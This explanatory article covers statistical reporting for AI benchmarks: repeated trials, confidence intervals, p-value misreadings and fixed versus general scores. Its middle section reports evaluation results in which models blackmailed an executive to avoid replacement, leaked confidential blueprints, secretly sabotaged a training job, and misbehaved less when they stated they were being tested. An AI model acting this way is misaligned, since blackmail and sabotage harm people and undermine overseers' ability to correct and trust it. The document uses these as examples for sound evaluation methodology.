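# Statistical reporting for AI benchmark claims: fixed prompt sets, repeated trials and the limits of p-values

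## How a benchmark score is produced and reported

A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to measure what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do or how it tends to behave. The models are mostly large language models, which are programs that take in and generate text. Some benchmarks test school mathematics or Python programming, while others measure conduct, such as how often a model goes along with a harmful request. Readers usually see the result as one percentage, which buyers, regulators and rival developers use to compare models.

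### From prompts to a headline number

A prompt is one test question, task or scenario; many papers call it an item. An evaluator sends the prompt to the model, the model writes an answer, and a grader turns the answer into a score. For a multiple-choice prompt, the grader can be a short program that compares one letter with the answer key. For a coding prompt, it can be a program that runs the model's code against tests. For free prose, the grader has to be a person or a second AI model, and both make mistakes. The score is often 1 for right and 0 for wrong, though some benchmarks give partial credit.

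One answer by the model to one prompt is a trial. Since a model may answer the same prompt differently the next time, evaluators often go through the whole set more than once, and each pass, with one trial per prompt, is a cycle. A run is one execution of the evaluation, with one setup in one period, however many cycles it contains. Here is an invented run with four prompts and three cycles:

| | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Prompt average |
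|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Prompt B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Prompt C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| Prompt D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Cycle average | 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% |

Each 0 or 1 is a trial, and the twelve trials make up the run. The headline score is 50%, but an evaluator who stopped after one cycle could have published 25% or 75% for the same model, depending on the cycle.

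*A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a post by the AI developer Anthropic, recommends averaging the scores on each prompt first and treating those averages as the data. If every prompt has the same number of trials, this gives the same headline score as pooling all twelve trials. The two scores can differ when trials are missing. If two of the trials on prompt D time out and the evaluator drops them, pooling gives 6 right out of 10, or 60%, while averaging by prompt still gives 50%.

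Behind each row lies a number that nobody observes directly: the average the model would reach on that prompt over endlessly many trials, its expected score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on prompt *i* as

s_i = x_i + ε_i

where x_i is the expected score and ε_i is a random part that averages out to zero. The table has both kinds of variation in it. The rows differ from each other because A is easy for this model and D is hard, and the variance of the expected scores across prompts is the between-prompt variance. Within row B the trials differ although the prompt stays the same, and that is within-prompt variance. Two tests can have the same headline and a different mixture. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a case in which a set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks. On word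 problems about small tables of data the models were fairly consistent on any given question and varied more between questions. On judging whether logical arguments are valid, it was the other way round.

If the evaluator continues to a hundred cycles, the table grows to 400 trials, and the average for prompt C settles close to its expected score. The four prompts, the instructions around them, the model version, the settings and the grader all stay the same. If the model correctly answers "1/2" to prompt D every time, but the grader rejects it because the answer key has "0.5", prompt D will score zero in all hundred cycles. A claim that rests on this run is therefore a single-run claim, whether the run had one cycle or a hundred. More cycles give a more precise estimate of how the model does on these prompts under this setup, but not of how it would do on similar prompts.

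### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model builds its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. With raw scores z and a setting T, known as the temperature, token *i* has the probability

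p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-service system that must choose between looking up an order, escalating the case, asking a question and refusing the request, with raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the system has a 64% probability of choosing the lookup. This rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 45% at 2. A long answer involves hundreds of such random draws, one for each token. Since the model computes each token from the text so far, an unusual draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

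An evaluator can set the temperature to zero so that the model always picks the most likely token, but this changes what is being measured. In an example from Miller, a model answers true/false questions, and its probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from one third to one across the questions. Its expected score is 67%. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly where that probability was above one half and always incorrectly where it was below, so its score rises to 75% even though the model hasn't changed.

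Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers either. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines asked one model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences arose because servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of rounded numbers. This changes the sums very slightly, which can be enough to change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. When the team replaced the routines with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000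 texts were identical.

Hardware can also affect a score. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the batch size, the number of graphics processors or their version can alter a model's answers and even its accuracy, especially in models that reason at length before answering. All the cycles of a run may share these conditions, and repeating the prompts on the same machines will not show how the results would differ on other machines.

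### The statistics that come with a score

Take a test of 100 unrelated true/false prompts, with one trial each, on which a model gets 62 right.

The standard error estimates how much the score would vary (its standard deviation) across repeated draws of 100 fresh prompts of the same kind. For right-or-wrong scores with one trial per prompt, it is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of prompts. For a score of 62% on 100 prompts, this gives √(0.62 × 0.38/100), or about 4.9 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts, because n is under the square root.

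A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it, in this case from about 52.5% to 71.5%. The 95% means that if many evaluators followed the same procedure and its assumptions held, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. Any one interval either contains it or does not. The chance that a repeat score falls inside the first interval is lower than 95%, because the repeat score also has random error. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, put that chance at 83% for two equally precise studies of the same quantity.

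A null hypothesis is a specific claim that the evaluator tests against the data, most often that there is no effect. Here it could be that the model is guessing, with a 50% chance of being right on each prompt. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test were true. A model that was guessing would get at least 12 more or 12 fewer right answers than the expected 50 in about 2.1% of 100-prompt tests, so p = 0.021. Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05.

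An effect size is the magnitude of a difference. Here it is 12 percentage points, which is how far above guessing the model scored. Researchers sometimes divide the difference by the standard deviation of the individual scores to get Cohen's d. The standard deviation here is about 0.49, so d is about 0.25.

### What a p-value does not mean

Statisticians had complained about the misuse of p-values for decades before the American Statistical Association took the unusual step of issuing a formal statement on them. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) sets out six principles, several of which correct specific misreadings.

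A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot also give the probability of that assumption. The most common misreading is that it does, so that p = 0.021 would mean a 2.1% chance that the model was guessing. Calculating that chance requires knowing how common guessing models are. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 models, 90 of which guess, with a test that 5% of guessing models and 80% of capable models pass. On average, 4.5 guessing models and 8 capable models will pass. More than a third of the significant results then come from guessing models, even though the threshold was 5%.

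It is also wrong to read p as the probability that chance alone produced the result. Greenland and colleagues stress that the p-value tests all the assumptions together, so a small one does not show which of them failed. If "true" is the right answer to 62 of the 100 prompts, a model that always answers "true" scores 62, and p is still 0.021, even though its answers don't depend on the prompts. The assumption that failed is that a model unable to tell which answer is right has an even chance on every prompt.

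The p-value does not measure the size of an effect either. A model that gets 60 out of 100 true/false prompts right has p = 0.057, while one that gets 5,100 out of 10,000 right has p = 0.047. Only the second result is "significant", though the first model beat guessing by ten percentage points and the second by one. A large p-value is not evidence that there is no effect, because the test may have been too small. The 0.05 threshold is also arbitrary. One more right answer would lower the first model's p-value to 0.035, and it would be odd to let a single true/false question decide what anyone believes about the model.

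A p-value loses its meaning when an evaluator runs many comparisons and reports only the significant ones. If an evaluator makes 20 independent comparisons where no real differences exist, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have p below 0.05. For this reason, the Association's statement asks researchers to disclose how many analyses they ran.

Greenland and colleagues note that even if the true effect is exactly as large as the observed one, an identical repeat of a study has a 50% chance of producing a larger p-value. A small p-value may therefore not recur, though people expect it to.

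Training prevents fewer of these errors than one would hope. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 surveys with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, doctors and statisticians. In one survey, 80% of methodology instructors accepted at least one of six false statements about a significant result. Some of the questionnaires had faulty questions, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. Confidence intervals seem to help somewhat. In a study of Australian students, 39% concluded that there was no effect when they saw non-significant results as significance tests, compared with 13% when they saw confidence intervals.

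### How developers have reported scores

For most of their short history, language-model benchmark results were reported without p-values or confidence intervals. According to Miller, the custom was to print the highest score in bold, often without testing whether the lead was larger than noise. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, did publish confidence intervals, as did the 2024 technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models for some of its tests. Leads of two or three points are common in benchmark tables, but HumanEval, a popular coding benchmark, has only 164 prompts, so a score of around 85% on it has a standard error of nearly three points.

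Calls for error bars grew from 2024 on. Miller's paper came out that November, and in 2025 *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, showed that without error bars, chance variation can be mistaken for a notable result. It examined a study by Mirzadeh and colleagues, who rewrote 100 school mathematics problems 50 times with new names and numbers and found the spread in models' scores across the 50 versions noteworthy. One small Llama model scored 74% on the original problems and between about 69% and 81% on the rewritten versions. That much spread would be expected from chance, because a score of 74% on 100 problems has a 95% interval of roughly 65% to 82%.

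Later work addresses how evaluators should compute the intervals. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual formula fails on small benchmarks. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, an ICLR 2026 post, found that adoption of such methods was still uneven.

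## Deciding what the claim is about

Before computing an error bar, an evaluator has to decide what the score is supposed to estimate. The statement "this model blackmails people" can mean that the model has done so at least once, that it does so in most trials of one scenario, or that it tends to do so in situations of a certain kind. A hundred trials of one scenario can prove the first claim and test the second quite well, but they are very weak evidence for the third.

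### Three kinds of claim

One confirmed instance is enough to show that a behaviour can occur. To confirm it, someone has to read the transcript (the record of what the model wrote and did), because the grader may have been wrong or the model may have misunderstood the situation. Further trials then add nothing to the claim. The scenario can be as contrived as the evaluator likes, as long as they mention it when stating the claim.

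No number of trials can prove the reverse claim, that a model never does something. A model that misbehaves in 1% of trials has a 37% chance of not misbehaving in 100 trials. If an evaluator sees no instance in n independent trials of a prompt, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 14% for 20 trials and 3% for 100. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, finds the same asymmetry when estimating what share of a benchmark's problems a model could ever solve. One success proves that the model can solve a problem, so the data give a lower bound on that share. But a problem that the model failed every time may still have a small chance of success, so the upper bound stays close to 100%.

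The fixed-set score measures how often a behaviour occurs on these prompts. Estimating it takes many trials, but it can be done with a few prompts or even one.

A claim about how often a behavior occurs on prompts of a given kind is about the general score. Testing it requires many prompts chosen to represent that kind, but one trial on each may be enough.

### What the agentic misalignment rates support

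Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers by sampling a few scenarios many times. Each model played an email assistant at a fictional company, with access to the company's messages. In the blackmail scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. In the espionage scenario, a competitor asked for a military contractor's confidential blueprints. A third scenario, which Anthropic calls extremely contrived, let the model cause the executive's death by cancelling an emergency alert. Anthropic varied the conditions, such as the model's goal and whether it faced replacement, and based most of its rates on 100 trials per model and condition.

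On the main blackmail prompt, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 trials, far more than the first kind of claim requires. In a control version with no threat to the model and no conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. A misunderstanding or a random glitch is therefore an unlikely explanation.

The 96% also supports a claim of the second kind. A 95% interval for this model, prompt and setup runs from about 90% to 98%, assuming that the grader (another Claude model, helped by some text matching) classified the transcripts correctly. Testing 96 out of 100 against none out of 100 in the control gives a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰, but that result applies only to the two prompts tested.

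The rates don't support a claim of the third kind. When the team kept the threat of replacement but removed the conflict over goals, GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to about zero and Claude Sonnet 3.7's from 65% to 1%. Llama 4 Maverick did not blackmail in any of the hundred trials on the main prompt, which was good evidence that its rate with that exact wording was below about 3%, but a small addition to the prompt raised the rate to 12%.

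The scenarios did not come from any wider collection either. The team repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often, and it closed off harmless ways out, for instance by implying that the rest of the board was unreachable. This probably pushed the rates above those in ordinary use. The rates are also a poor basis for ranking models, since nobody searched equally hard for prompts that would make the other models misbehave. There may be a downward bias too. In a separate test with 500 trials, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the trials in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. Anthropic's own conclusion is of the first kind. It calls the behaviours "possibilities" and says it had seen no evidence of them in real deployments.

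Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) are more explicit about the limits of their rates in a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They ran each model 20 times on one fixed scenario per behaviour. In a simulated AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a training job in 11 of 20 trials. They explain that their error bars cover only further trials of the same scenario. They consider 20 trials enough to show that a behaviour recurs in a model but too few to rank models, and they call the result "local evidence".

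A low rate can also apply only to scenarios like the ones tested. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios built like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models. Treating the near-zero rate as a general score would have made the model seem safer than it was.

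### The variance formula and its two readings

Suppose an evaluator puts N prompts to a model with R trials each. Let B be the between-prompt variance and W the within-prompt variance of a single trial, averaged over the prompts. The standard errors are then

general score: √((B + W/R)/N)

fixed-set score: √(W/(NR))

Both come from the law of total variance, which splits the variance of any quantity into the average variance within groups and the variance of the group averages. If many evaluators each drew N fresh prompts from the same population and ran R trials on each prompt, their headline scores would differ for two reasons.

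Chance in the trials would make evaluators' scores differ even if they all drew the same prompts. A single trial has variance W on average, so the mean of R trials on a prompt has variance W/R. Averaging over N prompts reduces this to W/(NR). Scores also depend on which prompts are drawn, since an evaluator who happened to draw easy ones would report a higher score even with endless trials. The expected scores have variance B from prompt to prompt, so the mean of N of them has variance B/N. Adding the two parts gives a total variance of (B + W/R)/N.

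If all evaluators must use the same prompts, the choice of prompts adds no random variation, so only the W/(NR) term remains. Both formulas assume that the trials are independent, and the one for the general score also assumes that the evaluator drew the prompts independently from the population.

Miller works through a case where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the prompts, so that B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. The two formulas then give these standard errors, in percentage points:

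| Prompts | Trials per prompt | General score | Fixed-set score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

As the evaluator runs more trials, the standard error for the fixed-set score goes to zero, but with 100 prompts the standard error for the general score cannot fall below 2.9 points, because B/N does not depend on R. Ye uses the extreme case of a benchmark on which the model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Every cycle gives exactly 50%, so the fixed-set score has no sampling error. With 100 such problems, the general score still has a standard error of 5 points, since another draw might contain 45 or 55 problems that the model can solve.

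The previous section's standard error for right-or-wrong scores, √(s(1 − s)/n), applies to the general score. With one trial per prompt, s(1 − s) equals B + W, so the formula accounts for chance in which prompts were selected. The standard error for the fixed-set score uses only W, which an evaluator can estimate only with at least two trials per prompt.

The two standard errors can differ widely on real data, as they do in Anthropic's espionage test, which gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals with 100 trials for each. The model leaked the blueprints in 2% of trials when its goal was to put ethical principles first and in 84% when its goal was individual autonomy, with an average of 34.5% over the eight goals. If each goal counts as one prompt, W is about 0.15 and B about 0.08. The standard error of the average is then 1.4 points for these eight prompts and about 10 points for goals of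 this kind. Even a million trials per goal would leave the second standard error at about 10 points. The 95% intervals are roughly 32% to 37% and 14% to 55%, and the second is still too narrow because 1.96 standard errors are not enough with only eight prompts.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

NIST's report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), starts from this distinction when analysing a benchmark. The report defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to them. These are the fixed-set score and the general score for tests that the evaluator marks right or wrong.

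The team compared ways of estimating benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, using data from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond contains difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology, BIG-Bench Hard contains varied reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite contains exam-style questions in several languages. NIST's summary shows the results for GPQA-Diamond. The estimated scores were nearly the same for both kinds of accuracy, but the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider. The usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy and needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The report also recommends mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each model. They can narrow the intervals but require more assumptions.

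NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Suppose model A beats model B by an average of 3 points over 100 prompts, but does far better than B on some prompts and far worse on others, so the gap's standard deviation across prompts is 30 points. With enough trials, an evaluator can be practically certain that A is ahead on these 100 prompts. But the standard error for the general gap is 30/√100, or 3 points, which is as large as the estimated gap itself. Another 100 prompts of the same kind could easily put B ahead. A buyer who reads "A scored significantly higher" therefore needs to know whether the test was about the gap on these prompts or the general gap.

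NIST doesn't prescribe either measure, but it asks evaluators to define the one they use. It notes that they often want to treat their questions as representative of a larger set, which makes generalized accuracy a reasonable choice.

### The objection that there is no population

All this assumes that the benchmark is a random sample from a wider population of prompts, which Miller describes as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. Benchmark authors mostly collect prompts in other ways. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their prompts and 7.0% used nothing else. Another 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get. Such datasets have their own quirks. AIME, for example, is a mathematics exam taken without calculators, so the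 question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A score on its problems would not predict how a model copes with larger numbers. On this view, B/N measures the variation from a random draw that never happened, and there is no real general score to estimate.

The facts behind this objection are correct, and the consequences can be serious. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) demonstrates them on PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which users graded every response they got from a language model. The experiment drew samples in which responses the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the rest, then analysed them as if they were random. As the samples grew, the intervals narrowed but the bias did not shrink, so the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value fell well below 95%.

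The gap between test performance and performance in real use can also be much larger than any error bar, and neither formula above would reveal it. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) discusses a medical case in which language models scored 95% in evaluation and 34% in deployment. It attributes 31 of the 61 points to test tasks that did not represent deployment conditions, and the other 30 to a scoring criterion that did not track the outcome that mattered.

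Still, accepting the objection justifies the narrower interval only for claims about the prompts in the set, and few people who look up a coding score care about those particular problems. An evaluator who wants to make a broader claim needs to do three things, which work best together.

The first is to state the population as narrowly as honesty requires. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 of the most recent free problems from the programming site LeetCode. The nearest population they could define was LeetCode's free public problems released in a window ending on 22 March 2026. They concede that even for this population, they took every problem in one window rather than a random draw. A reader can inspect a population this narrow and judge how closely the models' intended use resembles it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025)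 argues that more abstract conclusions from a benchmark score need stronger assumptions, each of which needs evidence. For example, "solves recent LeetCode problems" is easier to defend than "can program", and much easier than "can reason".

Evaluators who write their own prompts can do better by creating the population before sampling from it. In the espionage test, for example, a team could list 200 goals that companies might give an assistant and draw 40 of them at random. The general score would then estimate performance across all 200 goals, though readers could still dispute which goals belong on the list.

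The second is to report both targets, as Zhou and colleagues did. In their terms, B is sampling error if the problems represent a wider population; otherwise it only describes how much the problems differ. It is worth knowing in either case. The espionage rate ranged from 2% to 84% across the eight goals, which shows that it depends heavily on the goal, even without assuming that those goals represent a wider population.

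The same choice arises for other parts of an evaluation. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) used three language models, each with four versions of the instructions, to rate how appropriate language learners' replies were. One measure of the ratings' reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.93 when the three models were taken to represent language models in general and 0.98 when they were treated as the only models of interest. The higher figure is legitimate for a claim about those three models alone, and the paper says that "reports should state which claim is made".

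The third is to say that the general score probably lies in the wider interval if these prompts resemble a random draw from the stated population. Other sciences have long accepted such conditions. *Two spans of the bridge of inference* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, quotes an old paper by the statisticians Cornfield and Tukey, who compared inference to a bridge that crosses a river by way of an island. In their example, a geneticist experiments on flies of one race. Statistics supports extending the conclusion to that race, which is the island. The geneticist will usually, "and often wisely", extend it to the whole species or beyond, but that second span depends on knowledge of the subject. In an AI evaluation, the standard error for the general score applies only to prompts collected in the same way. Judging whether those prompts resemble what users will ask requires knowledge of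 the users.

The objection therefore weakens the wider interval, but it doesn't make the narrower one any better as evidence about new prompts. The wider interval accounts for chance in the choice of prompts but not for bias, so it is usually a lower bound on the uncertainty about a general claim.

### When the fixed set is the target

Some evaluations are not meant to generalise beyond the problems tested. Ye lists three cases: reporting performance on a fixed, published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, and auditing a fixed collection such as a bank of exam questions. A repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems, so the differences between problems are not sampling noise. Whether a claim is only about the fixed set depends on its purpose as well as the data. An evaluator can use the same results to judge whether one model beat another on a benchmark, which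 is a question about the fixed set, and whether a training method narrows the range of problems that models can solve, which is usually a general question.

A driving-theory test whose authority publishes every question is a clear example. If a developer wants to know how often a model would answer those questions correctly, the evaluator can ask it all of them, and W/(NR) is then the whole sampling variance. If there are too many to ask, the evaluator can draw a random sample. The claim is then about the general score again, but the population is a real list, so the objection about fictional populations does not apply.

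A list of specific open problems in mathematics is a different kind of fixed set. If a developer asks whether a model can solve any of 20 named problems, its average success rate on similar problems matters little. One correct proof is enough to show that the model can solve a problem, even if it failed in the 99 trials before.

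## Why repeating the same prompts overstates certainty

Someone has to write and check each new prompt, while another cycle through the same prompts takes only computing time. Evaluations therefore tend to have few prompts and many cycles. A p-value computed over the cycles can be tiny even when there are too few prompts to support a general claim.

### One experiment, two tests

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model agrees with mistaken medical claims more often when the user mentions being a doctor. The evaluator writes 40 prompts, each with a different mistaken claim, and tests each under two conditions, with the mention and without it. Running each prompt 25 times under each condition gives 1,000 trials per condition. The model agrees with the mistaken claim in 30% of trials with the mention and 24% of trials without it, a difference of 6 percentage points.

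The precision of that difference depends on two kinds of variation. First, the effect of the mention differs from prompt to prompt. In this example, the true per-prompt differences have a standard deviation of 0.20, or 20 points. If they follow a bell curve centred on 6 points, then on about 38% of prompts the mention makes the model less likely to agree. Second, answers to the same prompt vary from trial to trial, with a variance of 0.15 in each condition, so the difference between one trial from each condition has a within-prompt variance of 0.30.

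The evaluator can test the difference over cycles by subtracting one condition's score from the other's in each cycle and running a t-test (a standard test of whether an average differs from zero) on the 25 differences. Each cycle's difference is an average over 40 prompts, so its variance from cycle to cycle is 0.30/40 = 0.0075, and its standard deviation is 8.7 points. The standard error of the mean difference is 8.7/√25, or 1.7 points. The observed difference of 6 points is about 3.5 standard errors from zero, and p is about 0.002.

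The evaluator can instead average the 25 trials on each prompt in each condition and run the t-test on the 40 per-prompt differences between conditions. These differences have a variance of 0.04 + 0.30/25 = 0.052, or a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so the standard error is 22.8/√40, or 3.6 points. The p-value is then about 0.10, and the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 13 points.

Both tests use the same 2,000 answers and the same 6-point difference. If the evaluator runs more cycles and the observed difference stays at 6 points, the two p-values move further apart:

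| Cycles | Standard error, cycle test | p, cycle test | Standard error, prompt test | p, prompt test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.7 points | 0.002 | 3.6 points | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.9 points | below one in a billion | 3.3 points | 0.075 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 3.2 points | 0.065 |

The prompt test's standard error can't fall below 20/√40, or 3.2 points, because the 40 prompts remain a small sample and effects differ widely from prompt to prompt.

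### What the cycle test leaves out

The cycle test is appropriate for checking whether the difference on these 40 prompts would persist in more cycles. It very probably would, since the 95% interval for the average effect on these prompts is about 2 to 10 points. An evaluator needs the prompt test to learn whether the difference extends to mistaken medical claims in general.

The difference in cycle *c* is

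d_c = D + e_c

where D is the average of the 40 true per-prompt differences and e_c is the chance error in that cycle's trials. The cycle test estimates its standard error from how much the 25 values of d_c differ from each other. But D is the same number in every cycle. If the evaluator happened to choose prompts on which the mention has an unusually strong effect, so that D is 3 points too high, all 25 cycle differences are 3 points too high. They agree with each other just as well as before, so nothing in their spread reveals the problem.

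The two standard errors lead to different predictions. Going by these data alone, running another 25 cycles on the same prompts would reverse the sign of the difference about once in a hundred attempts, while using a fresh set of 40 prompts would reverse it about once in eight.

The cycle test can also produce false positives when there is no general effect. Suppose the mention raises agreement on some prompts and lowers it on others, with the same 20-point standard deviation and an average effect of exactly zero across all such prompts. An evaluator who draws 40 prompts and runs 25 cycles will then get p below 0.05 from the cycle test about a third of the time. This rises to 60% with 100 cycles and 87% with 1,000. The prompt test has a false-positive rate of about 5% in all three cases.

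Making the model less random makes this worse. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* points out that a low temperature makes repeated runs more consistent but does not reduce the variance between prompts. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answers in every cycle, so the 25 cycle differences are identical. Their standard error and the p-value are then both zero, even though the evaluator has only 40 pairs of answers, each copied 25 times.

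### The design effect

Survey statisticians have long had a formula for this loss of information. It is cheaper to interview ten people in one village than one person in each of ten villages, but neighbours tend to resemble each other, so the ten interviews in one village reveal less about the country. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, applies the survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula to repeated answers. With R trials per prompt, the design effect is

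1 + (R − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between prompts. In the notation of the previous section, ρ = B/(B + W).

An evaluator who treats all NR trials as independent computes the variance of the average as (B + W)/(NR). Multiplying this by the design effect gives (B + W/R)/N, the variance for the general score. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. If the prompts don't differ, ρ is 0, the design effect is 1, and each trial counts as an independent observation. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, ρ is 1, the design effect is R, and the repeats add no precision.

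The example with the doctors measures a difference, so the calculation uses the variances of differences. B is 0.04 and W is 0.30, which makes ρ about 0.12. With 25 cycles, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.12, or about 3.8. If the evaluator pooled the 1,000 pairs of trials as though each came from a different prompt, the standard error would be 1.8 points, almost as small as in the cycle test. Multiplying it by √3.8 gives 3.6 points, as in the prompt test.

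Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size. The 1,000 pairs provide about as much information as 260 pairs on 260 different prompts. After 100 cycles there are 4,000 pairs, but the effective sample size is only about 316. It can't exceed N/ρ, in this case 340, however many cycles the evaluator runs. Even an intraclass correlation of 0.12 matters, because the design effect multiplies it by the number of repeats.

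Miller calls a standard error pooled over all the answers "inconsistent", which in statistics means that it does not settle on the right value as the data accumulate. Averaging the answers to each prompt first, as Anthropic's post recommends, avoids the problem and requires no estimate of ρ.

### Effect sizes depend on the unit too

Researchers often recommend reporting effect sizes because, unlike p-values, they aren't supposed to shrink or grow with the amount of data. A raw difference of 6 points meets that standard. Cohen's d may not, because it divides the difference by a standard deviation, and an evaluation with repeated trials has several to choose from:

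| Standard deviation used | Its size | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Single trials | 44 points | 0.14 |
| Per-prompt differences | 22.8 points | 0.26 |
| Cycle differences, 40 prompts | 8.7 points | 0.69 |
| Cycle differences, 160 prompts | 4.3 points | 1.39 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so the same 6 points can count as a small effect or a very large one. An evaluator could make d as large as they liked by adding prompts. The last two rows differ only in the number of prompts. Averaging over four times as many prompts halves the chance variation from cycle to cycle, so d doubles from 0.69 to 1.39 even though the model's behavior is unchanged.

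The d calculated from per-prompt differences doesn't grow with the number of prompts, but it does rise with the number of cycles, from about 0.10 with a single cycle to 0.30 with unlimited cycles, because extra trials remove chance variation from each prompt's average. A reader can't interpret any of these values without knowing which standard deviation the evaluator used. The raw difference, reported with the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences, is easier to understand. In this example, the average effect is 6 points, and the effect on individual prompts typically differs from that average by about 20 points.

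A further problem is that language models' answers often vary less than people's. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes a hypothetical study in which a manipulation significantly shifts a model's moral judgements, although all its ratings lie within 0.3 points of each other on a 7-point scale. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.1, a shift of 0.1 points would give a d of 1, the same as a shift of 1.5 points among people whose ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5.

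### The same error in psychology and ecology

Researchers in other sciences, including psychologists experimenting with words, made this mistake long before anyone evaluated a language model. Suppose a researcher asks 50 people to read 20 nouns and 20 verbs and finds that they read the nouns faster. The researcher has taken two samples, one of people and one of words. If the statistical test accounts only for chance in the choice of people, a small p-value means that other readers would probably also read these 20 nouns faster than these 20 verbs. It does not show that people read nouns faster than verbs in general, because the researcher may have picked 20 easy nouns.

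The psychologist Herbert H. Clark named this error in a 1973 paper, *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. A factor is fixed when the researcher cares only about the cases tested, and random when those cases represent a larger population. The fallacy is to analyse the tested words as fixed and then draw a conclusion about words in general. According to *stimuli as fixed effect fallacy* (2012), a post on a psychological statistics blog, E. B. Coleman raised the problem in 1964, but it became prominent only with Clark's paper.

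Clark recommended tests that allow for chance in both samples. Many psychologists instead ran one test over people and another over words, and trusted a result if both were significant. That does not solve the problem, because each test still ignores the variation that the other measures. Three years after Clark's paper, Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* simulated such experiments with no true effect. In extreme cases, each test produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, which at a 5% threshold means in at least half of the experiments.

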